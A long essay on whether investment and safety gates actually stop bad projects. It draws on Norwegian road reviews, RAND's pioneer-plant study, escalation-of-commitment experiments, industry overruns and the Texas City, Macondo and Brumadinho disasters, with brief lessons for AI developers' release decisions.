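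Each project gets a cost target, which it should have a 50% chance of staying within, and a budget, which includes a reserve and should raise that chance to about 85%. *State of Norwegian Projects* (Klakegg, 2025) reports that 94 projects finished on average 4.4% over target and 4.8% under budget, and that 74% stayed within budget.

These results are good compared with those of the oil megaprojects, but they also show that the reviewers are still a little too optimistic. If the budgets were as safe as intended, about 14 of the 94 projects would have exceeded them, but about 24 did. If the projects were independent, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Only 41% finished below target, when half should have. An average overrun of 4.4% is also the amount that removed 22% of the net present value in the earlier example, so Norway's success and IPA's disappointing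 average may be more similar than they look.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the outside reviews and how much from better estimating. Welde and Klakegg (2022), in *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance*, studied 96 projects, about a quarter of which overran, and credited the combination of outside scrutiny and better estimating. But the road administration had started to estimate costs as probability ranges in the mid-1990s, several years before the reviews began, and its estimates might have kept improving without them.

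More direct evidence comes from road projects. *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) found that the external consultants' estimates were more accurate than the road authorities' own. It also reports very large overruns on smaller road projects and suggests reviewing some of those too. Comparing projects just above and just below the size at which review becomes compulsory would be an even stronger test, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike.

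The Norwegian figures count overruns only from the budget that parliament approves, so they leave out earlier increases in estimated cost. The Concept Research Programme (2016) listed the growth in estimated cost between the two reviews as a remaining challenge. *Construction cost performance under quality-gated framework* (2021), a study of 110 road projects, likewise describes rising costs during planning as a crucial problem. A road could double in price before the second review, come in on budget, and count as a success, even if few people needed it. The programme examines whether projects were needed by scoring them about five years after they open, but by 2023 it had covered only 29.

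The Ministry of Finance both funds the programme and runs the reviews, so these researchers are not fully independent. But they don't sell the method, and they publish their results in academic journals. Their work is the best evidence here that a compulsory outside check before the main money is committed can make an approved estimate more trustworthy. However, it covers public roads, railways, buildings, defence and computer systems, most of which use technology that engineers already understand.

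### When the technology is new

During the 1970s, cost estimates for making synthetic fuel from coal or oil shale kept rising much faster than inflation. The US Department of Energy paid RAND to find out how far it could trust them. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, found too few synthetic-fuel plants to study, so they gathered data on 44 plants that made chemicals, refined oil or processed minerals in the United States and Canada. Most of the plants included something that nobody had used commercially before. The 34 companies that supplied the data, five of them in minerals and metals, spent an average of six months and $10,000 per plant assembling the records.

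The sample was not random, because companies volunteered and had the final say over which plants to include. RAND did ask them not to choose any plant solely because its costs or performance had departed from expectations. RAND also wanted innovative plants, so the sample's averages are worse than the industry's.

Merrow and colleagues checked the accuracy of 106 cost estimates from 40 plants. They adjusted for inflation, changes in what the owner wanted, new regulations, strikes and bad weather, then divided each estimate by the plant's final cost.

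| When engineers made the estimate | Range they usually expected, as a share of final cost | Average result | One standard deviation either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| During research | 60% to 140% | 49% | 27% to 72% |
| Before the end of project definition | 70% to 130% | 62% | 40% to 85% |
| At the end of project definition | 80% to 120% | 78% | 63% to 92% |
| With at least 30% of engineering done | 90% to 110% | 83% | 71% to 95% |
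| With engineering nearly complete | 95% to 105% | 93% | 85% to 101% |

The estimate at the end of project definition mattered most to a gatekeeper, because the next step was a full engineering design. That design could cost 10% or more of the plant's total cost, so approving it normally meant approving the plant. At the end of project definition, a typical estimate for a plant that ended up costing $100 million was $78 million. Engineers expected their estimates to be too high about as often as too low, but the average estimate was too low at every stage.

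Inflation, regulation and all other outside events accounted for only about a quarter of the average shortfall, though companies tended to blame inflation and regulation for it. The rest came from what companies didn't yet know about their own plants. Managers sometimes rejected an estimate as too high. The estimators would then cut the reserve for surprises and replace cautious assumptions with hopeful ones, which usually made the estimate even less accurate. RAND left those cases out of its analysis, so the estimates that managers approved were probably less accurate than the table shows.

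Merrow and colleagues could explain 83% of the variation in accuracy with a few facts that a company would know early on. For a process that engineers had already proven at or near commercial scale, their equation was:

estimate ÷ final cost = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.0213I − 0.0114S + 0.00111C − 0.0401D

N is the percentage of the plant's estimated cost that goes to commercially unproven technology, I is the difficulty of controlling impurities (from 0 to 5), and S is the number of linked process steps. C measures how complete the estimate is, as the percentage of three easily forgotten items it includes. D measures how well the company has defined the project, from 2 for a fully engineered plant on a well-studied site to 8 for a plant with no site and no engineering. If the process is still in research and development, the coefficient on D rises to 0.0636.

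Suppose a familiar plant and a pioneer plant each have five process steps, a definition score of 5, and a $100 million estimate that includes one of the three items. The familiar plant uses no new technology and has no trouble with impurities. The pioneer has an impurity score of 3 and relies on a process still under development, and half its money will go to new technology. The equation predicts a final cost of about $111 million for the familiar plant and $175 million for the pioneer.

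If both companies prepare as thoroughly as possible, the definition score falls to 2 and the pioneer's process leaves development. The predicted cost of the familiar plant is then $98 million, close to the estimate, while the pioneer would still cost about $124 million. Individual plants will differ from these predictions, and RAND warned against applying its exact coefficients elsewhere. Preparation clearly helps a lot, which supports front-end loading, but it can't remove all of the error that comes with new technology. Reaching a score of 2 also requires a company to complete its engineering, which it normally does only after the most important gate.

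RAND also saw a benefit from having a standard to meet. The firms that appeared to estimate best had rules for how well defined a project must be before managers saw an estimate and first authorised funds. This finding offers some support for gates from outside IPA's client data, although Merrow worked on both, and the firms with rules may again have been better run anyway.

New technology affected how well the plants ran as well as what they cost. Owners usually assumed that a plant would produce 85% to 95% of its design capacity. RAND had production figures for 43 plants, and 22 of them were below 85% in the second half of their first year. The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94%, and the others averaged 66%. With other factors held constant, each new step was associated with a loss of about 10 percentage points.

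Plants that handled solids did especially badly, averaging 49% against 84% for those handling liquids and gases. That should concern mining companies, since processing ore means handling large amounts of solids. RAND suspected that engineers understood the behaviour of solids less well.

Merrow and colleagues found no relationship between building a small pilot plant first and either accurate estimates or good performance, though gaps in the data made this hard to test. They recommended that a demonstration plant be big enough to use commercial-size equipment. They expected the second commercial plant to perform much better than the first if its designers waited to see the first one running, were told what had been learned from it, and avoided unnecessary improvements that brought new uncertainties.

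An AI developer's gate decision is more like approving a pioneer plant than approving a Norwegian road. A new model may be larger than earlier ones or trained differently, and testers have to predict what users will manage to do with it. A good record of predictions about similar models would then be weak evidence about this one. The developer could follow RAND in listing what is new about each model, and demand more evidence when the list is long. It could also wait to see how one model behaves in use before approving a successor that depends on the same new methods.

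RAND's results also suggest comparing past predictions with what happened, because an AI developer that knows its tests usually err in one direction can allow for it. Few of the industrial companies did this well. Some kept no central records, and others investigated a failure, found its immediate cause, and confidently decided that it wouldn't happen again. Their estimates showed no trend of improvement over the roughly 12 years the sample covered. These companies could at least measure their mistakes, because an owner learns a plant's cost and output within about a year of opening it. An AI developer may never learn that it released a dangerous model if nobody misuses it or the misuse goes unnoticed.

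## When project gates stop a project and when they only ratify it

At a pioneer plant, honest and well-prepared gatekeepers can approve a bad project because nobody yet knows enough to see the problem. Other bad projects pass even though someone in the company saw the problem or would have seen it by looking. If a company detects a problem and continues anyway, better tests won't help, because the weakness is in s, the chance that a detection leads to a stop.

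### Money spent before the decision

Owners order some equipment before the final investment decision because it takes so long to make that waiting would delay the whole plant. Engineers may also need the equipment chosen before they can continue the design. Simple arithmetic shows how these early orders can lead to the gates that the Project Production Institute complains about, which only ratify a project.

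The earlier plant has an expected cost of $1,000 million and future cash flows worth $1,200 million today. Before the final investment decision, the owner spends $150 million on equipment that it could resell for $30 million. A new estimate then puts the total cost at $1,250 million. If the owner had bought nothing, it should cancel, because the plant would lose $50 million. But the owner now has only $1,100 million left to spend, so finishing the plant would bring in $100 million more than the remaining cost, while cancelling would bring in $30 million. The executives should therefore approve the plant.

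The company in this example in effect made its decision when someone signed the purchase order. Nobody was biased or careless at the later meeting. The company could have kept the choice open by treating the order as a separate investment decision or by negotiating better cancellation terms. If it could recover more than $100 million of the $150 million, cancelling would again be the better choice.

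### How bad projects come to look good

A gatekeeper usually learns about a project from documents that the project's own team has prepared. In *‘Enhanced front-end loading’ aims for assurance in project planning*, the consultants Richard Westney and Justin Dahl argue that companies confuse complete documents with correct ones. In their example, a scheduler assumes that thousands of construction workers will get visas for a refinery in a developing country as quickly as workers did for a plant in a European industrial park. The schedule would pass a check for completeness, but the project could still start months late.

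Westney and Dahl think following the process can make this worse. A team that has produced every document tends to believe it has done everything right, but the documents mostly cover risks inside the company, such as late design changes. The team then pays less attention to market prices and new regulations. Westney and Dahl are consultants who sell help with this problem, and they give no data on how common it is. Still, their account fits RAND's finding that engineers were usually too confident in their estimates even at the end of project definition.

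People sometimes change the numbers on purpose. Wolfson (2021), in *Improving Project Gatekeeping Through Stakeholder Alignment and Behavioral Decision Making*, says that probing questions at a gate might reveal that someone pressed the engineers to alter the contingency reserve or the score for how completely they had defined the work. He adds that gatekeepers want to believe the numbers because the numbers give them a reason to approve or reject a project.

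Competition for funds also favours bad estimates. Suppose two plants would each cost $1,000 million and produce cash flows worth $1,200 million. One team estimates carefully and reports a net present value of $200 million. The other forgets several items, puts the cost at $850 million and reports a net present value of $350 million. A company with money for only one plant will pick the second. IPA's *Defending the Front-End Loading (FEL) 1 Gate* warns of this effect at the earliest gate, where some companies' cost estimates can be wrong by 50% in either direction.

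### Reviewers who can't say no

In most companies, the first stage belongs to the business unit that wants the project. Headquarters has told the unit to find promising investments, and the people who prepare the business case usually work in the unit too. IPA considers it almost impossible for a unit to police the gate for this stage by itself. It recommends that the corporate finance department build or check the economic model, and that a central group of estimators do the same for the cost estimate. Oil and mining companies also have a corporate group check how much oil or ore is in the ground.

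These checks achieve little if the gatekeepers can ignore them. In some companies, a project stops if the head of a specialist department refuses to endorse it. More often, a board drawn from several departments hears the reviewers and decides. IPA thinks such a board works well when its members have similar seniority, but easily becomes a rubber stamp if one member can dismiss the others' concerns and push the project through. An outsider who knows only that six executives approved a project can't tell whether one of them decided for the rest.

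Choosing who should do the reviews is also hard. Westney and Dahl have seen three arrangements work, each with a drawback. Reviewers inside the projects department know the work but may be too close to the people they review. An outside firm starts out independent but may come to seem part of the team. Auditors have more distance, but teams become defensive around them and are then less likely to volunteer bad news.

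Companies tend to add a review after a project that should have been stopped goes wrong. According to IPA, the failures that prompt these additions are often one-offs. The added reviews delay every later project but benefit few, and eventually the company cuts them back so far that the gate no longer works. According to the Project Production Institute, outside checks can also make teams focus even more on passing the gate. A company could avoid some of this by recording which failure each review was meant to catch, so that anyone who later wants to save time knows what they are removing.

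### IPA's study of the first gate

IPA's article reports a 2014 study by Paul Barshop and Annalynn Jacob of how companies do their earliest project work. They asked IPA's clients how often projects at this stage met a real business need, how often the team had explored the alternatives thoroughly, and how often the economic analysis was robust. The most common answer was "sometimes". IPA says that about eight in ten companies prepare some projects carefully and others haphazardly.

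The study then looked at how companies checked the work. It distinguished assurance from endorsement. Assurance is an independent review given to the gatekeeper as evidence, while endorsement is a manager's signed statement that the work was done properly, and the manager is accountable for it. For each company, IPA counted the types of review carried out on three parts of the business case (the project charter, the cost estimate and the economic model) and added the counts into an index. Only companies with a high score had consistently good early work.

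The result makes sense, since assurance gives the gatekeeper a second opinion and endorsement gives someone a personal reason to get the work right. But IPA combined the two in one index, so we can't tell whether a company needs both or could manage with a lot of one. The finding also doesn't mean that every company with many reviews did good work. The companies that do these checks may simply be the better-run ones, as with IPA's comparison of project values. The study measured the quality of preparation, not how often these companies stopped a bad project.

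### Why people continue with failing projects

Researchers have tested the decision itself more directly by studying escalation of commitment, in which people keep investing in something after learning that it is failing. Schmidt (1996), in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, describes Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, which began this research. Some business students, playing a finance executive, chose which of a company's two divisions would receive $10 million. Others were told that a predecessor had made the choice. When the chosen division did badly, the students who had picked it themselves gave it the most new money.

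In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), Boulding, Morgan and Staelin asked senior executives whether to continue a product launch that had gone wrong. Between 45% and 100% chose to continue, depending on the condition. In a control condition, 27 of 41 chose to stop. The researchers also gave the financial information to 20 academic experts, all of whom chose to stop.

In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) asked 142 people, about two-thirds of them business students and the rest mid-level managers, to consider a truck-valve maker that could spend $2.5 million on machinery to launch an improved valve. An analyst expected the valve to be profitable, but two years later it had a poor market share because of a production fault that nobody could correct. The company could sell the equipment for a guaranteed sum well above the expected value of carrying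 on. Of the 130 people whose answers the researchers kept, 68 (52%) chose to carry on.

If 48% is a fair estimate of s, even a gate with perfect tests would stop only about half of the failing projects it reviewed. That is close to the 50% in the earlier worked example. But these participants had no real money at stake and no customers or colleagues to disappoint, so the figure could be too high or too low for a real company.

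In the 2006 study, some participants had made the launch decision and expected it to help their careers, while others had only given a confidential opinion to a boss who decided alone. The first group continued more often, but once the researchers accounted for what each person now believed about the valve, involvement made no statistically clear difference (p = 0.12). The study's explanation is that people who had started out optimistic gave the bad news too little weight. It is reasonable to let earlier evidence count, but the analyst had already included it in the new forecast, so these people were in effect counting it twice.

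So a new gatekeeper who has absorbed the original business case may not be much better than the original one. The question isn't settled, however, because *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) still describes the effect of involvement in the first assessment as robust.

Schmidt's own experiment, for a doctorate supervised by Roger Calantone, looks more like a stage-gate process. He gave 285 business people a car sensor to assess at three successive gates. Top management had said it must win 30% of the market and make a profit, and the outlook got steadily worse:

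| | First gate | Second gate | Third gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | 28% (forecast) | 24% (forecast) | 19% (actual) |
| Annual profit | $2.2 million | $0.7 million | Loss of $1.5 million |
| Already spent | $0.5 million | $3.675 million | $15.675 million |
| Cost to continue | $3.175 million | $12 million | $0.25 million |

At the first gate, 84.4% of those who had chosen the sensor themselves continued, against 69.4% of the others. This is only weak evidence of irrationality, because the forecast was just below the target and still showed a profit. At the second gate, about 36% of all participants continued, down from about 77% at the first, so most people did respond to bad news. Novelty weakened that response. At the second gate, 43.3% continued when Schmidt had described the product as highly innovative, and 29.6% when he had not. Schmidt and Calantone, in *Are Really New Product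 Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, suggest that excitement about really new products makes managers reluctant to end them. If so, gatekeepers may be slowest to stop the projects whose costs are hardest to predict.

Schmidt also told half of the participants that the forecasts came from sales staff whose past figures had been extremely unreliable, and the other half that they came from prestigious research firms with accurate records. The source had no effect on their decisions. Gatekeepers may therefore give an independent review no more weight than the project team's own figures.

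Some experiments have found little or no escalation. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) tested whether people would rather reinvest in projects that were doing badly than in ones doing well, and found little sign of this among 365 subjects. Schmidt objects that the groups were small and that the researchers don't seem to have checked whether their set-up worked. He also discusses a 1990 study in which oil-drilling experts became less willing to continue as the number of dry wells rose. He thinks its scenarios left out the social pressure of a real exploration project. That objection is fair, but the study does suggest that experts can read clear and repeated failures correctly.

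Real companies seldom get such clear signals. *Stage-Gate Escalation*, a study of the former phone maker Sony Ericsson, found that early business cases were too uncertain for anyone to disprove. Better information arrived later, but by then people were focused on finishing the project and were discouraged from updating the case. When someone did revise a case downwards, the extra attention it drew within the company seemed to make cancellation less likely. The study covers only one company, but it shows how a project can pass every gate without being seriously tested.

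### Stopping rules and fresh decision-makers

The 1997 experiment with executives tested five remedies. Giving people better information did little, as did asking them to set their own stopping rule at launch. The two most effective remedies were committing people in advance to a rule they had not written and bringing in a new person to decide whether to continue. Bringing in a new person worked slightly better, but neither remedy removed the bias completely.

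A stopping rule can backfire when a project narrowly misses the threshold. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave the valve case to 128 business students and told some of them that the product needed at least 25% of the market. Its share had slipped to 23.75%. Of the students given the rule, 72.6% continued, compared with 50.8% of the others. The effect was largest among people who had not launched the product, 68.8% of whom continued with the rule and 35.5% without it. A second experiment, with a 10% minimum and an actual share of 9.5%, gave a similar result.

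Liang attributes this to people treating the minimum as a target, so that they ask whether the product can gain another percentage point instead of whether it is worth having. Liang's finding probably doesn't contradict the 1997 result, since Liang deliberately tested near misses. The students could also override the rule, and most of them did. Whoever sets a rule of this kind needs to specify in advance what happens after a near miss and who, if anyone, can make an exception.

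In Liang's data, a new decision-maker helps more clearly when there is no such target to meet. Without a rule, 64.5% of newcomers stopped the product, compared with 33% of the people who had launched it. If a test detects 60% of bad projects, the earlier formula gives a catch rate of 39% with newcomers, up from 20% with the people who launched the product. The exact numbers wouldn't carry over to a boardroom, but the gain comes without any improvement in the test.

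### Two projects that passed and overran

In October 2014, Sasol, a South African fuels and chemicals company, estimated that a chemical complex in Lake Charles, Louisiana, would cost $8.9 billion. By May 2019 its estimate had risen to between $12.6 billion and $12.9 billion, according to Argus Media's *Sasol delays results on Lake Charles review*. This was the second increase that year, and it put the estimate $1 billion above Sasol's February forecast. Sasol attributed about $530 million of the $1 billion to adjustments to the February forecast itself, and about $470 million to additional events and remaining work.

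In the same announcement, Sasol (2019) said it had begun to separate the staff who controlled the project's costs and schedule from the finance function, and had put a senior vice president in charge of project controls. These checks were sensible, but Sasol introduced them after it had spent most of the money.

The board ordered a review of why the problems had not come to light sooner. In October, Sasol (2019) published the conclusions, which placed primary responsibility on the former leaders of the project management team and described their conduct as inappropriate, incompetent and "not transparent". Both of Sasol's joint chief executives left. KeyFacts Energy's *Sasol announces new CEO appointment* (2019) reports that management also found the company's internal control over financial reporting had been ineffective at the end of June.

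A board has an interest in concluding that the people below it were mainly to blame, and the review is legally privileged, so outsiders can't check its reasoning. But information really was lost. Westney and Dahl warn that if executives threaten project managers for requesting more money, the managers become reluctant to report rising costs early. Whether or not that happened at Sasol, a board can't act on a problem that its managers don't report. By the time the review finished, Sasol had spent $12.2 billion (Engineering News, *Sasol CEO-designate Fleetwood Grobler*), about 95% of the highest estimate, and no sensible gatekeeper would have stopped the project then. The review concerned reporting during construction, so it doesn't show whether a better gate in 2014 would have rejected the plant.

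Rio Tinto was managing an underground expansion of Oyu Tolgoi, a copper and gold mine in Mongolia. The 2016 budget was $5.3 billion, but the cost later rose to $6.75 billion, according to *Rio Tinto mismanagement caused cost overrun at Oyu Tolgoi*. The work also fell 22 months behind schedule. Rio Tinto blamed weak rock, which had forced it to redesign the mine.

Its partners weren't convinced. Turquoise Hill, in which Rio Tinto held 51%, and the Mongolian state company Erdenes Oyu Tolgoi commissioned an independent review. The 157-page report found that the overrun was mainly due to mismanagement (Tumurtogoo, 2021, *Mismanagement to blame for $1.4bn cost blowout at Gobi Desert copper mine*). In a letter reported by Mining Technology, Rio Tinto's head of projects replied that the reviewers had taken "a narrow view" of how the ground conditions affected the work.

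Both sides had an interest in what the review found. Mongolia was negotiating with the mine's foreign investors for a larger share of the benefits, according to The UB Post (2021), so a finding against Rio Tinto helped its case. Rio Tinto had its reputation as a mine builder to protect. It owned 51% of Turquoise Hill, which owned 66% of the mine, so its share of the mine was only about a third. Most of any overrun therefore fell on other shareholders and the Mongolian state, while Rio Tinto ran the project and explained its problems. The review could assign blame for the overrun, but it came too late to prevent it.

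### Two projects that stopped

Statoil, the Norwegian oil company now called Equinor, planned to develop its Johan Castberg field in the Barents Sea with a floating platform and a pipeline to shore. In June 2013 it postponed the investment decision, citing rising costs, uncertainty about how much oil the field held, and a change in Norwegian tax. Oil was then selling for around $100 a barrel, so falling prices can't explain the postponement, although the slump from 2014 made a cheaper design more urgent. Engineers replaced the platform and pipeline with a production ship, and in 2017 Statoil submitted a plan estimating the cost at about 49 billion kroner, roughly half the earlier estimate. The postponement led to a cheaper design, but the field still cost considerably more than the 2017 estimate by the time it began producing in 2025.

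Prices had more to do with the decision at Olympic Dam, a copper and uranium mine in South Australia. In August 2012 BHP announced that it would not go ahead with a giant open pit there and would look for a less expensive design. It blamed subdued commodity prices and higher construction costs. Less than a year earlier, BHP had committed $1.2 billion to early work and equipment with long delivery times. The whole expansion would have cost many times that amount, so the early spending hadn't made continuing the better choice, the way it did in the example of the $1,000 million plant.

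Neither company publicly credited a reviewer with finding a flaw. That is weak evidence about what happened inside, because a company would rather blame the market or the tax system than its own plans. Reviewers may well have helped produce the higher cost estimates. But on the public record, both projects stalled mainly because of rising costs and, at Olympic Dam, weak prices as well.

The gates still mattered, because both companies had to decide whether to proceed before committing most of the money. Sasol had already decided to proceed when oil prices fell by nearly half in the three months after October 2014, and it kept building.

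Statoil and BHP held back projects that no longer looked like good investments. Neither case shows a gate stopping a profitable project, which an AI developer's safety gate may have to do.

### Conditions for a gate that can stop a project

The gate has to come before the commitments that would settle the decision, because those commitments change the costs of stopping and continuing, whether or not they also bias the gatekeepers. Where early spending is unavoidable, the gatekeepers should approve it separately and know how much they would recover by cancelling. An AI developer could apply this by waiting until after the safety review to promise customers a launch date.

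Someone other than the project's leaders should write the stopping rule before the results arrive. The experiments support this better than they support asking a team to set its own limits. The rule should cover near misses, because that is when people are most tempted to continue.

Someone who did not approve the earlier stages should make the decision, or at least be able to block it. That person should see the value of continuing alongside the value of stopping, without first seeing the presentation that persuaded everyone else. This condition and the stopping rule have the strongest experimental support, although most of it comes from hypothetical business cases.

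Reviewers also need a way to reach the gatekeepers without going through the project's managers, and no single gatekeeper should be able to dismiss their findings. The evidence for this is weaker, since it comes from IPA's observations of its clients and from cases like Sasol's. A company that punishes people for reporting bad news will undo much of the benefit, even if its reviewers are formally independent.

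A gate that meets these conditions may still stop very few projects. IPA hopes for this, because teams that expect a serious review should prepare better work. The number of projects stopped is therefore a poor guide to how well a gate works. A better guide is a case where the gate held back a project that its sponsors still wanted to pursue, including who made that decision and what they had been told.

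## Safety sign-offs in refineries, wells and tailings dams

The industries that use investment gates to protect owners' money also hold safety reviews to protect lives, and a wrong approval in one of these reviews can kill people within hours. Investigators have documented some of these approvals in far more detail than companies usually publish about their investment decisions. In the three disasters below, someone had evidence of danger before the accident. At a Texas refinery, the main review never took place. On an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, the crew explained away a failed test. In Brazil, an auditor certified a dam with a very thin margin of safety.

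### Texas City: a review that nobody held

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a processing unit after a month of maintenance. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which shot out of a vent stack and exploded. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007) gives the fullest account.

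Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, had calculated from 15 years of records that incidents were ten times as likely while a unit was starting up as during normal operation. The refinery therefore had a pre-startup safety review. A technical team led by the operations superintendent had to verify the alarms, instruments, procedures and training, and someone had to sign that all non-essential people had left the unit and neighbouring units. Senior managers then authorised the startup.

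This time the team never met. The policy was still a draft marked "For Comment", although the refinery had been applying it to startups like this one for two years. The area's process safety coordinator didn't know it applied.

Lower-level checks did take place and found real faults. Operators reported that the tower's liquid-level instrument needed repair, but supervisors decided that the schedule left too little time and planned to fix it after the startup. Operators also found a pressure valve that wouldn't move, and a supervisor who knew about it signed that all the control valves had been tested and worked. When technicians began checking the critical alarms, a supervisor told them there was no time, then initialled the checks as complete. A trainee, following a supervisor's instructions, initialled the steps that covered staffing and unsafe conditions.

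The tower was 170 feet tall, but the faulty instrument covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. Liquid flowed in for about three hours before any significant amount flowed out, and the reading drifted down as the tower filled:

| Time on 23 March | Level the instrument showed | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
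| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

One high-level alarm had sounded at 3:09 that morning and stayed on all day, but a backup alarm never sounded. During startups, operators routinely filled the tower past the level that triggered the first alarm, so it did not indicate anything unusual.

The pressure came from the schedule and, before that, from the budget. Shortly after BP bought Amoco, BP's chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at the company's refineries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting by Amoco and BP had left the Texas City refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe.

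The missing review probably would not have prevented the deaths if managers had signed it the way the supervisor initialled the alarm checks. But one item on its list, which required non-essential people to leave neighbouring units before a startup, might have saved most of the victims even with every instrument still broken. All 15 died in or near trailers that BP had put there for contractors working on a neighbouring unit.

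The Texas City refinery needed a gate that people couldn't pass by forgetting about it, such as a lock on the feed valve that only a named manager could release. It also needed signatures backed by evidence. A supervisor can initial an alarm check in a second without doing it. If the sign-off also required a printed test record with times and readings, a supervisor who skipped the check would have to forge the record, which is harder to do and easier for someone else to catch.

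### Macondo: a failed test that the crew accepted

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig was finishing BP's Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. They had pumped cement to the bottom of the well to keep oil and gas out, and heavy drilling fluid, known as mud, was also holding them back. BP wanted to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater so that the rig could leave. After that, the cement would have to hold back the oil and gas by itself.

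A negative-pressure test checks whether the cement in a well seals it. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure outside, closes the well and monitors it. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows. Rising pressure means something is leaking in.

The pressure climbed three times, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011):

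1. The crew opened the drill pipe to let the pressure out but couldn't get it below 260 pounds per square inch (psi). When they closed the pipe, it rose to 1,262 psi.
2. They noticed fluid leaking down past a rubber seal around the pipe and tightened the seal. This time they reached zero, but the pressure rose again to 773 psi. About 15 barrels of fluid had come out, when three to five would have been normal. Nobody had worked out beforehand how much to expect.
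3. They released the pressure through a second pipe, the kill line. Over the next half-hour or so, the pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 psi. That is roughly what the oil and gas would have produced if there had been no cement at all.

BP's two supervisors on the rig recognised that 1,400 psi was a problem. According to BP's witnesses, an experienced member of the drilling crew, employed by the rig's owner, Transocean, told them the pressure came from a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above the rubber seal pressed down on it and passed the pressure into the well. He said this happened all the time. He died that night, and Transocean disputes these accounts. Every industry expert the investigators asked said that no such effect exists. Even if it did, releasing the pressure would have got rid of it.

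The crew then repeated the test on the kill line, partly because BP's permit named that pipe. The kill line stayed at zero for 30 minutes, and they accepted this as a pass. But the two pipes led to the same place, so their pressures should have matched, and the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi. The kill line was probably blocked, possibly by a thick fluid that BP had used to separate the mud from the seawater. BP had never tested the fluid for this purpose. It chose the fluid because pumping it through the well first would let the company dump it at sea instead of treating it as hazardous waste.

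The well blew out that evening, killing 11 men. The National Academies also traced the accident to the decision to continue despite the results of repeated tests.

Haste explains less here than at Texas City. BP was trying to save rig time, and it had changed the plan for closing the well at least four times in nine days. But the crew spent about five hours preparing, running and discussing this test. The National Commission's lawyers thought the crew had assumed the cement was good, then kept testing and explaining the readings until the results fit that assumption. The leaking seal may have made this easier by giving them a real, harmless explanation for the first odd reading.

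Repeating a test until it passes weakens it, even if everyone is honest. Suppose a test misses a real leak 10% of the time and its errors are independent. If the crew runs it up to three times and accepts any single pass, the chance of missing the leak rises to 27% (1 − 0.9³). A retest should count only if the testers can explain why the earlier result was wrong and have checked that explanation.

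Little required the crew to accept the first result. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and regulators didn't require one. The final written procedure said only to conduct a negative test, and one of the supervisors later admitted they hadn't discussed what to do if it failed. BP also let the supervisors approve the result without asking anyone on shore. One of them did speak to an engineer in Houston about an hour after the test. The engineer had the well's data on his screen, but the supervisor told him the problems with the test had been resolved. According to Claims Journal's *BP Workers Not Consulted Before Oil Rig Accident* (2011), BP's onshore officials later said they would have insisted on more testing if consulted, though they had an incentive to say so and the claim can't be checked.

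This test gave the right result, so a more sensitive one would not have helped. BP needed to write down in advance which pressures and volumes would count as a failure, and to require the crew to stop and call shore if they saw them. Some of its other supervisors already calculated the expected figures routinely.

### Brumadinho: a certificate with a thin margin

Mines store the wet, crushed rock left over from processing, called tailings, behind dams that are often built partly from the same material. On 25 January 2019, one of these dams collapsed at the Brazilian company Vale's iron-ore mine near the town of Brumadinho, and the mudflow killed 270 people.

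Vale needed an outside auditor to declare the dam stable, and the German inspection company TÜV SÜD did so in 2018. In its report, the company raised concerns about drainage and monitoring but said the dam met the minimum legal requirements for stability (Insurance Journal, 2019).

Engineers express a dam's margin against failure as a factor of safety, the strength available to resist sliding divided by the strength needed to prevent it. At 1.0 the dam is about to fail. In a drained analysis, engineers assume that loads change slowly enough for water to seep out from between the grains. In an undrained analysis, they assume that the water is trapped and takes some of the load, which reduces the friction between the grains and, in the extreme case, causes the material to liquefy.

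TÜV SÜD's undrained factor of safety was 1.09, according to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019). Guidance for that kind of analysis called for at least 1.3. A dam with a factor of 1.09 can lose about 8% of its strength before it fails, compared with 23% at 1.3.

The calculated factor of 1.09 was itself doubtful because it depended on unreliable water-pressure readings. None of the instruments for detecting movement inside the dam had been installed properly, and nobody had studied what might trigger liquefaction. Suppose the error in the calculated factor has a standard deviation of 0.1, which may be too low given such poor data. A dam with a calculated factor of 1.09 then has about an 18% chance of a true factor below 1.0, where it would fail if something made it behave in an undrained way. At 1.3, the chance is about 0.1%. A margin of safety exists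 largely to cover such errors, so the auditor should have asked for a larger one when the data were this poor.

The analysis also predicted that the whole dam would fail at once, which is close to what happened. Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, described a sudden collapse. They found that the dam had been only "marginally stable" and that slow internal movement and heavy rain had brought it down (The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel*). Wates (2024), in *Application of bursting pressure and conventional drained behavioural theory*, notes that the drained factor of safety had been adequate, so someone who saw only that figure would have had no reason to worry.

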